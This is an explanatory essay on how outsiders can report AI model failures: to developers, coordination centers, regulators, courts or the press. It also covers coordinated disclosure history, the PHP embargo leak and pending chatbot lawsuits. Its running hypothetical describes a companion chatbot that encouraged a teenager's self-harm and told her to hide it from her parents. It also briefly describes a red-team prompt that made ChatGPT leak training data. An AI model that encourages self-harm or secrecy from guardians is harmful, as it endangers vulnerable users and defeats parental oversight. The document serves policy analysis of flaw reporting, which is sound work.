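# Lawsuits, Publicity and Private Reporting of AI Model Failures

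## Who finds AI failures and where they can take them

People outside an AI company discover many of its models' failures. Users run into them by accident, researchers go looking for them, and authors recognize their own sentences in a chatbot's answer. They can report a failure privately to the developer, the company that made the model, or take it to a regulator, a journalist, an open database or a court. In software security, the custom is to tell the maker first and publish later. People who study AI disagree about whether that custom suits models that talk to the public, and lawsuits by families and publishers against chatbot companies have intensified the disagreement.

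In a hypothetical case, a mother in California finds two months of conversation with a companion chatbot on her fifteen-year-old daughter's tablet. The girl had told the chatbot that she was thinking of hurting herself, and it encouraged her and advised her to keep it from her parents. She did hurt herself, and is now in treatment and recovering. The company that sells the app rents the underlying language model from a larger developer. The mother wants to protect her daughter and stop the chatbot from doing this to other children, and she has to decide whom to tell.

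### What the mother has found

Each reporting channel accepts only some kinds of problem, so the terms for these problems matter. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common AI reporting form, defines four of the five terms below. The other, behavioral failure, is narrower and separates a model's output from the software around it.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
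| Flaw | Any condition or behavior of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not it has yet done harm | A model gives out private addresses, against its developer's own rules |
| Behavioral failure | A flaw in what a model says or does | The chatbot encourages self-harm once a conversation has run long enough |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident, in the vocabulary of security professionals | A bug in the app lets a stranger read other users' chats |
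| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident, in the vocabulary of safety engineers | The app checks nobody's age, and its model tends to agree with whatever users tell it |
| Incident | A real event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy | The girl injures herself after the chatbot's encouragement |

*FLARE-AI* gives "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same definition; they differ only in which profession uses them. The definition of "incident" is less settled. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. If the mother had found the chats before her daughter acted, Wei and Heim would still call it an incident, but Longpre and colleagues would do so only if the chatbot's replies had broken a policy.

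The mother therefore has two things to report: her daughter's injury, which is a past incident, and the model's encouragement of self-harm, which is a behavioral failure that other children may still encounter. A court deals mainly with the injury, while an engineer needs to know about the behavior and, ideally, how often it occurs. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* recommends that reports about a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears, which a parent with one transcript cannot do.

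### Who the outsiders are and what they want

Injured users and their families usually know little about how the industry is structured, and they complain to whoever sold them the product. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers who had problems with products went to the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time, the manufacturer 26 percent and a government agency 10 percent. If the mother does what most of these consumers did, she writes to the app company, and the model's developer may never hear of her complaint. Most developers sell their own chatbots directly, so the seller and the developer are often the same firm, though Wei and Heim expect more companies to come between developers and users. Families may also need money, which repairing the chatbot doesn't provide. Social Media Victims Law Center's *ChatGPT Lawsuits for Suicide & Self Harm (2026)*,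 a page on which the plaintiffs' firm seeks clients, lists treatment costs, future care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering among the losses that a claim may cover.

Unlike the mother, researchers can run the same conversation five hundred times and count how often the model fails. But a developer's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and Longpre and Appel argue that a broad reading of such terms deters people from looking for flaws. They ask developers for a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules in good faith, and for a way for researchers to track their reports. Many researchers also want to publish their findings because their careers depend on it.

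When a model recites their work, publishers and other rights holders want payment or an end to the copying. A filter that stopped a model from reciting a newspaper's articles would not address the newspaper's objection to the model's training, and could make the copying harder to prove. Publishers therefore have less reason than researchers to welcome a fix made without publicity.

Campaign groups look for cases that can change a rule or a whole industry's practice, and they often work with law firms. Michigan Public (2024) reported that an advocacy group, the Tech Justice Law Center, helped represent the parents in one suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, alongside the Social Media Victims Law Center. Journalists want stories they can check, and their stories can prompt others to act. 404 Media reported that, after one news story, a group of senators demanded answers from Meta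 and a digital rights organization filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency.

Lawyers who represent injured people commonly work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the client recovers. The Social Media Victims Law Center offers those terms, with a free first evaluation. This arrangement lets families without savings sue, but it also gives firms a reason to prefer cases with grave injuries, good records and a defendant that can pay. *Parent's Guide* (Geisler, 2026), a law firm's marketing page about chatbots and self-harm, refers parents to mental health professionals, a crisis line and the firm itself, but doesn't suggest telling the chatbot's maker. The page is weak evidence of what the firm's lawyers advise clients in private, but it may be the first thing a parent finds when searching.

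### Where a report can go

The developer's own form or email address is free to use and reaches the people who could change the model. Longpre and Appel write that many companies provide only an email address, which gives outsiders no way to report anonymously or to stay involved while the company reproduces and fixes the flaw. Longpre and colleagues report that even experienced AI researchers have trouble finding the right address. The mother can write to two companies but cannot tell whether either has read her message.

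A bug bounty pays outsiders for reports of flaws that fall within its stated scope. Longpre and Appel note that developers that include AI systems in their bounties often accept only security flaws. Such a bounty would probably cover a bug that exposes strangers' chats, but not a chatbot that encourages a child to hurt herself when no attacker is involved.

A coordination center receives reports of flaws and passes each one to every company affected. Software security has long had such centers, including the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Longpre and Appel propose one for AI because a flaw in one model often appears in similar models. Their Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to developers, app makers and government agencies, and then to the public after an agreed delay, which security researchers call an embargo. Such a center would suit the mother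 well because she cannot tell whether the fault lies in the app or in the model.

Incident databases such as the AI Incident Database accept submissions from anyone, filter them and publish the results. Their operators cannot order companies to act. Wei and Heim find that these databases lack backing from industry and government, often omit details that engineers would need, and may do little for accountability beyond raising awareness.

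People who find AI failures can report them to regulators, including state attorneys general. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) explains that every state has a statute against deceptive business practices, that many of these statutes also cover unfair practices, and that state attorneys general are their main enforcers. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2025) has invited residents to file complaints about chatbot companies that they believe are breaking the law. Attorneys general can also sue. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes a case in which Kentucky sought a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits. They can press companies without suing, too. The Connecticut Attorney General's Office announced that a coalition of attorneys general had written to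 AI firms asking for commitments to change by January 16, 2026. A penalty paid to a state does not automatically compensate the injured family.

California has a more specialized channel, a portal where members of the public can confidentially report "critical safety incidents" under the state's 2025 law on frontier AI (Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists these incidents as tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A report about a conversation that harmed one child would not meet this definition. The mother would also learn little from the portal about other people's cases, because the public cannot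 use records requests to obtain the reports that companies and their employees file there (CalMatters, 2025). The state is to publish a summary starting in 2027.

The press can warn other parents within days, though the girl would lose some privacy. A court is slower, but it is the only place on this list where the mother can seek money for her daughter and compel the company to disclose its files.

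She may use several of these routes, but the order matters because, for legal reasons, each step can change how useful the later ones are.

### The law she would meet

Negligence, or carelessness that causes harm, has four elements according to the tort law chapter of a college textbook, RVCC's *Chapter 4*. The defendant must have owed a duty of care, breached it, and by that breach caused actual harm. Causation is hard to prove in chatbot cases. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian (2026) expects such claims to depend on causation and the facts of each conversation. California's test is whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and a company could answer the mother by pointing to her daughter's earlier distress.

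In a product liability claim, the plaintiff must show that the product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings and that the defect caused the injury, but need not show that the company was careless. It remains unsettled whether a chatbot is a product, because courts have traditionally treated software as a service or as a vehicle for ideas. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let claims proceed over the chatbot's design, such as the alleged absence of age checks and of a way to report problems, but dismissed claims over what the chatbot had expressed. (Geisler writes in the guide for parents that the judge held a chatbot's output to be a product, which overstates the ruling.) The judge also allowed claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying model. On that reasoning, the mother could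 sue both companies, and her claims would be stronger if they concerned the missing safeguards rather than the chatbot's words. As of August 2026, cases of this kind had not produced findings on the merits.

Notice means that a company had been told of a danger. It matters because a seller's duties continue after the sale. Under a New Mexico jury instruction published by NMOneSource, a supplier who later learns of a risk must use ordinary care to avoid it. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025), a model jury instruction, covers makers who became aware of a defect after the sale and failed to recall or repair the product or to warn about it. The mother's email arrives after her daughter's injury, so it cannot prove what the company knew before then. It may help another family's lawsuit more than her own, because it can prove what the company knew before the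 next child's injury.

Notice can also expose a company to punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 3940. Punitive Damages*, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes despicable conduct in knowing disregard of other people's safety. Against a company, the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 3947. Punitive Damages* also requires proof that an officer, director or managing agent was involved, for example by authorizing the conduct or by knowing of it and approving it afterwards. An email that reached a senior executive who then did nothing might therefore help a plaintiff much more than one that never left the support queue. California allows no punitive damages for wrongful death, as the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 3924. No Punitive Damages* (2025) records, so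 a claim for an injured child who survives can include punitive damages that her parents' claim for her death could not.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over documents and answer questions under oath. California Courts' *Discovery in civil cases* adds that a party can subpoena outsiders and can request a medical or psychiatric examination. The mother's lawyer could ask for earlier complaints about the chatbot and internal test results, and the company's lawyers could ask for the girl's therapy records.

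All this assumes that the evidence still exists. Both sides, including the injured one, must preserve it once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. In *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC et al* (2022), a job discrimination case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona found that the plaintiff's duty began in May 2018, when she started collecting evidence, although she did not hire her lawyer for the lawsuit until July 2020. She had deleted Facebook posts about losing her job and could not recall when, but the judge found that she had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them. Federal judges can order measures to repair the harm when evidence is lost this way, and can dismiss the case if the party meant to keep the evidence from the other side. A mother who deletes the chatbot account in disgust after she has begun to think of suing runs that risk. Screenshots alone may not be enough.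 Character.AI lets users edit a chatbot's replies and labels the edited ones, so in the suit that Michigan Public covered, the parents' lawyers had to state that nobody had altered the logs.

Companies hold far more of the evidence and may routinely delete it. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge hearing the publishers' copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have erased, including chats that users had deleted, as VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* recounts. OpenAI's obligation to keep saving new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to retain those already set aside, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. A letter from the mother that describes an injury and hints at a claim could oblige a company to preserve her daughter's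 chats, though a vague complaint through a feedback button might not.

Most of what discovery turns up can still stay secret. In a confidential settlement, the company pays and the family agrees not to disclose the terms, and sometimes the facts. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used such settlements, along with broad court orders sealing documents, to keep product defects from the public. A settlement would pay for the daughter's treatment, but other parents might never learn what happened. Lawmakers could also weaken the link between reporting and liability through evidentiary protection, a rule that nobody may use a report in court against the person or company that made it.

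### Three positions and four questions

Some people think the mother should tell the developer first. They favor coordinated disclosure, in which a problem is reported privately, the developer gets time to fix it, and the report is published afterwards. Others think she should go first to a court, a regulator or the press. They argue that a company can ignore a private report, and that liability and publicity force changes and warn other users. A third group wants a protected public channel, where outsiders and companies report to a public body that spreads the lessons and whoever reports has legal protection.

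Much of the disagreement depends on facts about how people and companies behave. One question is whether keeping a behavioral failure quiet protects anyone when a lonely teenager can trigger it by accident. Another is whether the prospect of a lawsuit stops injured people from telling the developer, or whether most would never have written to it anyway. It also matters whether researchers gain or lose by reporting privately, after accounting for fees, credit, legal risk and delay, and whether developers act on what outsiders tell them. If developers mostly do act, the mother's email could protect other children sooner than any lawsuit, but if they mostly don't, those children will keep talking to the same chatbot while she waits.

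## The case for telling the developer first

People who favor telling the developer first point out that only the company that runs a model can change it. A judge or a reporter can put pressure on the company, but an engineer there still has to reproduce the failure and repair it, and a direct report reaches that engineer soonest. Someone who reports a flaw privately can also still go public three months later, whereas publication can't be undone and may show strangers how to exploit the flaw. On this view, the mother loses little by writing first to the app company and the model's developer, as long as she names a date after which she will go elsewhere.

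Software security took about twenty-five years to work out how much depends on that date.

### How software security arrived at deadlines

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that spread through the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). When someone reported a flaw, CERT/CC told the company that made the software and generally published a warning only once a patch was ready.

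Many researchers came to think that this was too lenient on vendors. A vendor could leave a report unanswered for months because nobody outside knew about it, and some vendors threatened the people who spoke up. In 2002, after someone in a small research group called SNOsoft published code that exploited a hole in a Hewlett-Packard operating system, the company threatened the group with legal action under US copyright law, but soon backed down. In 2005 the network equipment maker Cisco sued Michael Lynn, a researcher who had just described a flaw in its routers at a conference.

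Some researchers turned to full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw immediately instead of waiting for a fix. From 1993 they could do this on a mailing list called Bugtraq. They argued that attackers might already know about a flaw, that users could protect themselves only if they knew too, and that public embarrassment would make vendors fix it faster. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier was still defending the practice in 2007, arguing that vendors had ignored private reports until researchers started publishing. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, had argued against it in a 2001 essay. He called it "information anarchy" and pointed to a run of destructive worms that used flaws researchers had described in detail.

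Coordinated disclosure combines private reporting with publication by keeping the report private only until a fixed day. In October 2000 CERT/CC began publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, started in 2014 with a 90-day limit. For vendors, the international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing warnings, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and repairing flaws. Neither standard sets a number of days, so the deadline remains a custom that reporters enforce themselves.

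Governments have since written the practice into their rules. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) reports that US civilian agencies must have disclosure policies and that software makers in the European Union must adopt coordinated disclosure under the Cyber Resilience Act. It adds that following the procedure also helps researchers, because it is evidence of good faith if a vendor turns hostile.

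### One disclosure, from report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a bug in the companion app that lets strangers read other users' chats. He confirms it with two accounts of his own, so he reads nobody else's messages. On day 0 he writes to the company's security address with steps to reproduce the bug, the app version and his publication date, ninety days away.

The company acknowledges the report, and its engineers follow the researcher's steps to reproduce the bug. If they can't, they ask him for more detail. Once they can, they judge how serious it is, look for the same mistake elsewhere in their code, and write and test a fix. If other companies' apps contain the same faulty component, CERT/CC can warn them. The company reserves a number in the CVE list, a public catalog of software flaws, so that everyone can refer to the same bug. It ships the fix on, say, day 60, and then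 both sides publish and the researcher gets the credit.

If the company doesn't answer and the researcher's first email gave no publication date, he can only keep writing, and the company faces no consequences for another month of silence. If the email did give a date, the company knows that on day 90 its customers, competitors and the press will learn about the bug and the three months' warning it had.

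The threat to publish works only if the company believes it. In January 2015 Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk, and it is hard to see how publishing early helped them. But other vendors learned that Project Zero would enforce its deadline. Google soon added a grace period of up to fourteen days for vendors with a patch almost ready. By Google's count, vendors fixed 93 percent of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported under its 90-day limit from 2019 to 2021, and the average time to a fix fell from about 80 days to 52. Project Zero is a famous team backed by Google, though, and an unknown researcher might not do as well.

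### Why a vendor left alone patches late

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, built an economic model of the deadline. A social planner, such as CERT/CC, sets a protected period of T days before publication. The vendor then chooses the day τ to release a patch. The cost of the patch, C(τ), falls as the vendor takes longer. Users' losses from attacks, L(τ, T), grow each day without a patch, and grow faster after day T, when every attacker can read about the flaw.

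In simplified form, the planner wants the lowest total cost to everyone:

$$C(\tau) + L(\tau, T)$$

The vendor minimizes something smaller:

$$C(\tau) + \lambda L(\tau, T), \quad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

Here λ is the share of users' losses that the vendor bears, for instance through lost sales, a damaged reputation or lawsuits. Users minimize the sum of their own losses from attacks and the effort of protecting themselves, either by installing the patch or by working around the flaw.

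The vendor delays the patch until the money it saves by taking one more day equals λ times what users lose in that day. The planner would count the full loss and patch sooner. The vendor therefore patches too late, even if it is competent and means well, because most of the damage falls on other people.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of a deadline. Suppose a patch costs $900,000 divided by the number of days the vendor takes, so a 30-day patch costs $30,000 and a 90-day patch costs $10,000. Suppose also that users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $9,000 a day once it is public but unpatched, and that the vendor bears one ninth of those losses.

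| Policy | Vendor patches on | Cost of patch | Users' losses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never publish | Day 90 | $10,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Publish at once | Day 30 | $30,000 | $270,000 | $300,000 |
| Publish on day 30 | Day 30 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The vendor patches the flaw equally fast under immediate publication and the 30-day deadline. Under the deadline, however, the patch arrives on the day of publication, so users never spend a day with a public flaw and no patch. Arora, Telang and Xu find that the patch and publication can also coincide in their general model.

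Defenders of full disclosure would object that the users in this table don't act on the news. An extension of the model lets some of them work around the flaw, and the planner then shortens the protected period. But total losses can rise, because the users who protect themselves leave the others worse off. A parent who hears about the companion chatbot can easily avoid the problem by deleting the app, which weakens the argument for long secrecy in her case.

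The model also shows that legal liability can serve the same purpose as a deadline. If courts made the vendor pay for all of its users' losses, λ would be 1, and the vendor in the example would patch on day 30 without a deadline.

Data on real vendors support the same conclusion. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that ran a public database of flaws. They estimated that public disclosure made a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors patched severe flaws faster and were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. Open-source vendors were faster than others.

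This is decent evidence that publicity speeds up patches, but the published flaws weren't chosen at random, so they may have been easier or more urgent to fix in ways the data do not capture. The study also measures what happens after publication, whereas a deadline is supposed to work beforehand, through the threat of publication. Project Zero's figures are more direct evidence of that threat's effect, though they have no comparison group.

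### The PHP leak of October 2026

A deadline protects users only if the flaw stays secret until the patch is ready. In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind some 70 percent of websites, did not stay secret that long. They could let a stranger run code on a web server without a password.

The PHP project had known about part of the problem for two years. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs in 2024 while fixing something else. The security team, which made decisions by consensus, had several possible fixes, each with serious drawbacks. Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation now calls "a structural failure".

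On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI program, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported more ways to exploit it on August 24. The fix became the foundation's top security priority. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, dates the final version of the fix to October 18 and counts 390 changed files. The flaw had been an internal concern for two years, but it was fixed within ten weeks of an outside report. That supports telling the developer first, although the proof of a working attack may have mattered more than any publication date.

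The participants had planned to publish on October 22. On the afternoon of October 20 the flaws' catalog numbers began to circulate online, and the secret came apart in several places within hours:

- An anonymous post appeared on the forum Hacker News and came down again, but screenshots of it had already spread. One forum user later admitted to breaking the embargo and denied having known about it (Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*).
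- Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports the foundation's view that the video sped up other people's attempts to write attack code.
- watchTowr, another security firm, confirmed in public that the flaws were real.
- Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch in advance, shipped it to customers before the official release, which let attackers study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it.

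Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified shipping early. Barnes (2026) disputes those reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. PHP brought its release forward by a day, to October 21.

AI strained this embargo in three ways. It helped several teams find the same flaw within two weeks of each other, which suggests that hostile researchers may soon be able to do the same. It also shortened the time between a hint of a flaw and an attack. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that the companies wanted the patches released together with the news because current models write exploits so quickly. Finally, it gave the maintainers many more reports to sort through. The PHP Foundation counts more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, compared with 15 catalogued flaws published since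 July 1.

It is less clear how much harm the leak did. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) records the first request resembling an attack on the firm's decoy servers at 21:57 UTC on October 20, about seven hours after the leak and sixteen hours before the fix. The decoys could not be broken into, so they recorded only attempts. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, puts the first attempts on October 17, before the leak. If that is right, someone outside the circle already knew of the flaw, and the embargo was protecting users less than its members believed. The PHP Foundation found no working exploit among those it saw circulating on the evening of October 20. Hundreds of sites went offline as a precaution or to patch. Attackers later succeeded in some cases, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found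 no mass attacks. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, concluded that the world had largely avoided a wave of hacked websites.

Another PHP flaw offers a rough comparison with full disclosure. It became public two days after the October patches, and *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP scheduled its fix for November 19. Users had to wait almost four weeks for a fix to a critical flaw that anyone could read about. If Calif had published in August, they would have waited about ten weeks. Ten weeks of private work still left one of the October fixes incomplete, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the November release also had to repair it.

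The PHP case supports shorter embargoes known to fewer people. In the invented example above, if AI-assisted attackers raised users' losses during the secret period from $1,000 to $4,000 a day, the best day for the patch would move from day 30 to day 15. But engineers have to be able to meet the deadline, and changing 390 files in the core of a programming language is hard to do in two weeks.

### Adapting the practice to AI

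A hosted chatbot is in one respect an easier case than PHP. Greig cites an estimate from Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch, because their owners run old versions or neglect them. A company that changes the chatbot on its own servers changes it for every user at once. People who want AI flaws to go to the developer first can fairly claim that a successful report buys more protection there than it does in ordinary software. (Models that anyone can download lack this advantage.)

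AI is harder in other respects, and Cattell and colleagues designed their version of coordinated disclosure around the difficulties. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so one bad answer may prove nothing. A spam filter that misses an email is working normally, but a method for getting any email past it is worth reporting. Some outputs, though, are unacceptable even once. What counts as a flaw also depends on what the developer built the model to do. An output that breaks the developer's promises about a children's tutor may be ordinary for a raw model sold to programmers.

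Their answer is to make the developer write its promises down in two statements added to the model card, a document that describes a model. The first gives the system's intent as specifically as possible. For example, a developer might promise images that are safe for children, or a false alarm rate of 0.001. The second gives the system's scope, including known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within the next year. They then define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the stated intent and scope, which is narrower than the definition in the *FLARE-AI* form.

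A report goes through these steps:

1. The user submits at least one input, the output that the model should not have produced, and an argument that the pair violates the card.
2. The developer checks that the evidence matches the complaint.
3. The developer decides whether the behavior violates the card. It may also reject the report on statistical grounds, or ask for more data.
4. If the developer rejects the report for any reason, the user can appeal to an independent adjudication panel.
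5. The panel may ask the developer for data that supports the rejection, and can examine confidential material that the user may not see. If it sides with the user, the flaw gains official recognition and the developer is supposed to start fixing it.
6. An automated system keeps the examples and reruns them on later versions, because a repaired failure can return when the developer retrains the model.

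The panel is the largest departure from ordinary security practice. When a software vendor rejects a report, the researcher's main option is to argue the case in public. Cattell and colleagues think that works badly for bias or political speech, where a few selected examples can make a sound model look bad and a company can dismiss a real pattern as noise. Often only the company has the data to settle the dispute, and Cattell and colleagues don't want it to be the only judge.

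The mother could submit her single transcript to this process and argue that encouraging a child to hurt herself is a failure that should not happen even once. The company might reply that its card describes an entertainment product for adults. Cattell and colleagues anticipate this with a "common use" clause, which brings a use within the card's scope if enough people have adopted it, even if the developer never planned for it. If many teenagers confide in the chatbot, the panel could take up her report. Still, the developer writes the card and runs the process, and the proposal gives the panel no power to punish a company that ignores it. Cattell and colleagues also assume that companies will want to hear about their flaws, which may not be true of a company that fears a lawsuit.

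*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and 33 co-authors, addresses another weakness, the lack of any shared route for reports. In their summary of the paper, Longpre and Appel write that many researchers who find flaws don't report them, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. The paper proposes a standard flaw report that identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy it breaks, and includes tags that help the recipient set priorities. It also calls for the legal protections for researchers and the coordination center that Longpre and Appel recommend. Google and Microsoft staff were among the co-authors, so there is interest in the idea within companies that would receive the reports.

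The center matters most for timing. Publishing a flaw early is dangerous when it appears in many models, since the first developer to fix it would expose the others. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the publication date and handle developers' requests for more time, so that neither the finder nor any one company controlled the timing. CERT/CC has done this for software, and the finding that vendors respond more slowly without it gives some reason to expect that a center would help.

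### Whether anything holds AI developers to a date

Critics object that the analogy leaves out the deadline that made coordinated disclosure work. A software vendor that ignores a report expects it to be published on day 90, but no such deadline applies to a parent's email to an AI developer.

The objection goes too far as a claim about what is possible, because outsiders can set a deadline for an AI company without its consent, as Project Zero did with vendors. In 2023 a team made up largely of Google researchers found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a single word forever, would eventually stop and output passages from its training data, including strangers' contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, at the end of the standard 90 days. Cattell and colleagues use this case as their example of how a researcher and a developer can cooperate. The flaw was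 a behavioral failure, so a deadline can be set for fixing a model's outputs as well as the software around it.

The objection is stronger when applied to what a deadline can achieve. With PHP, outsiders could inspect the patch and test whether it worked. A chatbot company can block one phrasing of a request and leave the underlying tendency in place. Cattell and colleagues also point out that users often can't tell which version of a model they are talking to. A developer could therefore meet its deadline with a fix that no outsider can check. Rerunning the original examples on later versions would help, but only if the company allowed it.

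It also matters who reports the failure. The researchers who wrote to OpenAI had an audience waiting for their paper, while the mother has no technical reputation. She can still set a deadline in her email and say that she will take the chats to the state attorney general or a lawyer once it passes. That gives the company a reason to answer whether or not anyone reads a security bulletin, but her private report then gets its force from the channels that the developer-first position asks her to put off.

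## The case for going to court, a regulator or the press

If it takes the threat of a lawsuit or a state investigation to make a company respond to a complaint, the mother might reasonably start there. People who take this view would have her take the chats to a lawyer, the state attorney general or a reporter first, so that the company hears about the problem from someone it has to answer.

### What outside pressure can do

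Without a lawsuit, the girl's family or its insurer pays for her treatment. A successful suit is the only reliable way to move that cost to the company that sold the app and profits from it, although the lawyer takes a share of the money recovered.

Making the company pay may also protect other people's children. In the economic model of patching described above, damages make the company bear more of its users' losses, and how much more depends on how many injured people sue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an age check would cost the companion app's maker $2 million a year and prevent twenty injuries, each costing a family $250,000. The check would save families $5 million, so it is worth having. If all of them could sue and recover their losses, the company would install it. But if only one family in five recovers its losses, the company expects to pay $1 million in damages and saves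 money by not installing the check.

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out a remedy in a 1998 article on punitive damages. If injured people recover with probability *q*, a court should multiply each award by 1/*q*:

$$\text{award} = \frac{\text{loss}}{q} = \frac{\$250{,}000}{0.2} = \$1.25 \text{ million}$$

The company would then pay four successful families a total of $5 million, which is the whole loss. American courts don't set punitive damages this way, and California requires malice, oppression or fraud, so ordinary carelessness doesn't qualify. State penalties can make up part of the shortfall, because a state can count violations without waiting for each family to come forward. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation in its suit against OpenAI, according to PPC Land (2026).

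The third argument is that evidence uncovered in discovery about a company's tests, complaints and decisions can help people who had no part in the original case. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) cites sworn testimony by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and the private diary of Greg Brockman, its president. Both came out in a separate lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, over the company's turn toward profit. No flaw report would have produced either one. But they mostly concern money and the candor of Sam Altman, the chief executive, so they show the reach of discovery better than its value for safety.

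Finally, a lawsuit can warn other parents of the danger years before a verdict, and even if the plaintiff loses, because the complaint that opens it is normally public as soon as the plaintiff files it. A news story can warn them even sooner, and reporters can sometimes get insiders to talk even though they can't compel them to. Florida's complaint relies heavily on an April 2026 *New Yorker* article for which the reporters interviewed more than a hundred people. However, readers get one side's account before anyone has tested it.

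### The chatbot cases as of December 2026

That caution applies to every allegation in the complaints below. By early December 2026, none of these cases had produced a reported finding that a chatbot caused an injury or that its maker broke the law. Each complaint mentions earlier warnings, which could establish notice.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. Her complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* alleged that the early warnings came at Google, which considered a chatbot the founders had built there too risky to release, and that Character.AI failed to respond adequately when her son wrote about harming himself. The defendants settled with her in January 2026, before any jury had considered whether the chatbot contributed to his death. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree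 to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that they also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties ninety days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, over the suicide of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam. The case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still pending. The Raines allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm while ChatGPT went on talking to him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their further allegation that OpenAI blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations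 about self-harm. OpenAI denies causing the death and says ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than a hundred times.

In January 2026 a judge grouped the Raines' suit with twelve others so that they could share discovery and settle common legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) notes that one plaintiffs' lawyer objected. A year after the Raines filed, the court was still organizing the plaintiffs' lawyers. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported in August that the court had appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee.

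A related suit is closer to the mother's situation. Paul Hebert, who founded a group for people dependent on AI, sued OpenAI in May 2026 over psychological harm. According to Tech Observer, he alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications sent in 2025. If he can prove that OpenAI was told of a danger and did nothing, his private reports will be evidence against it.

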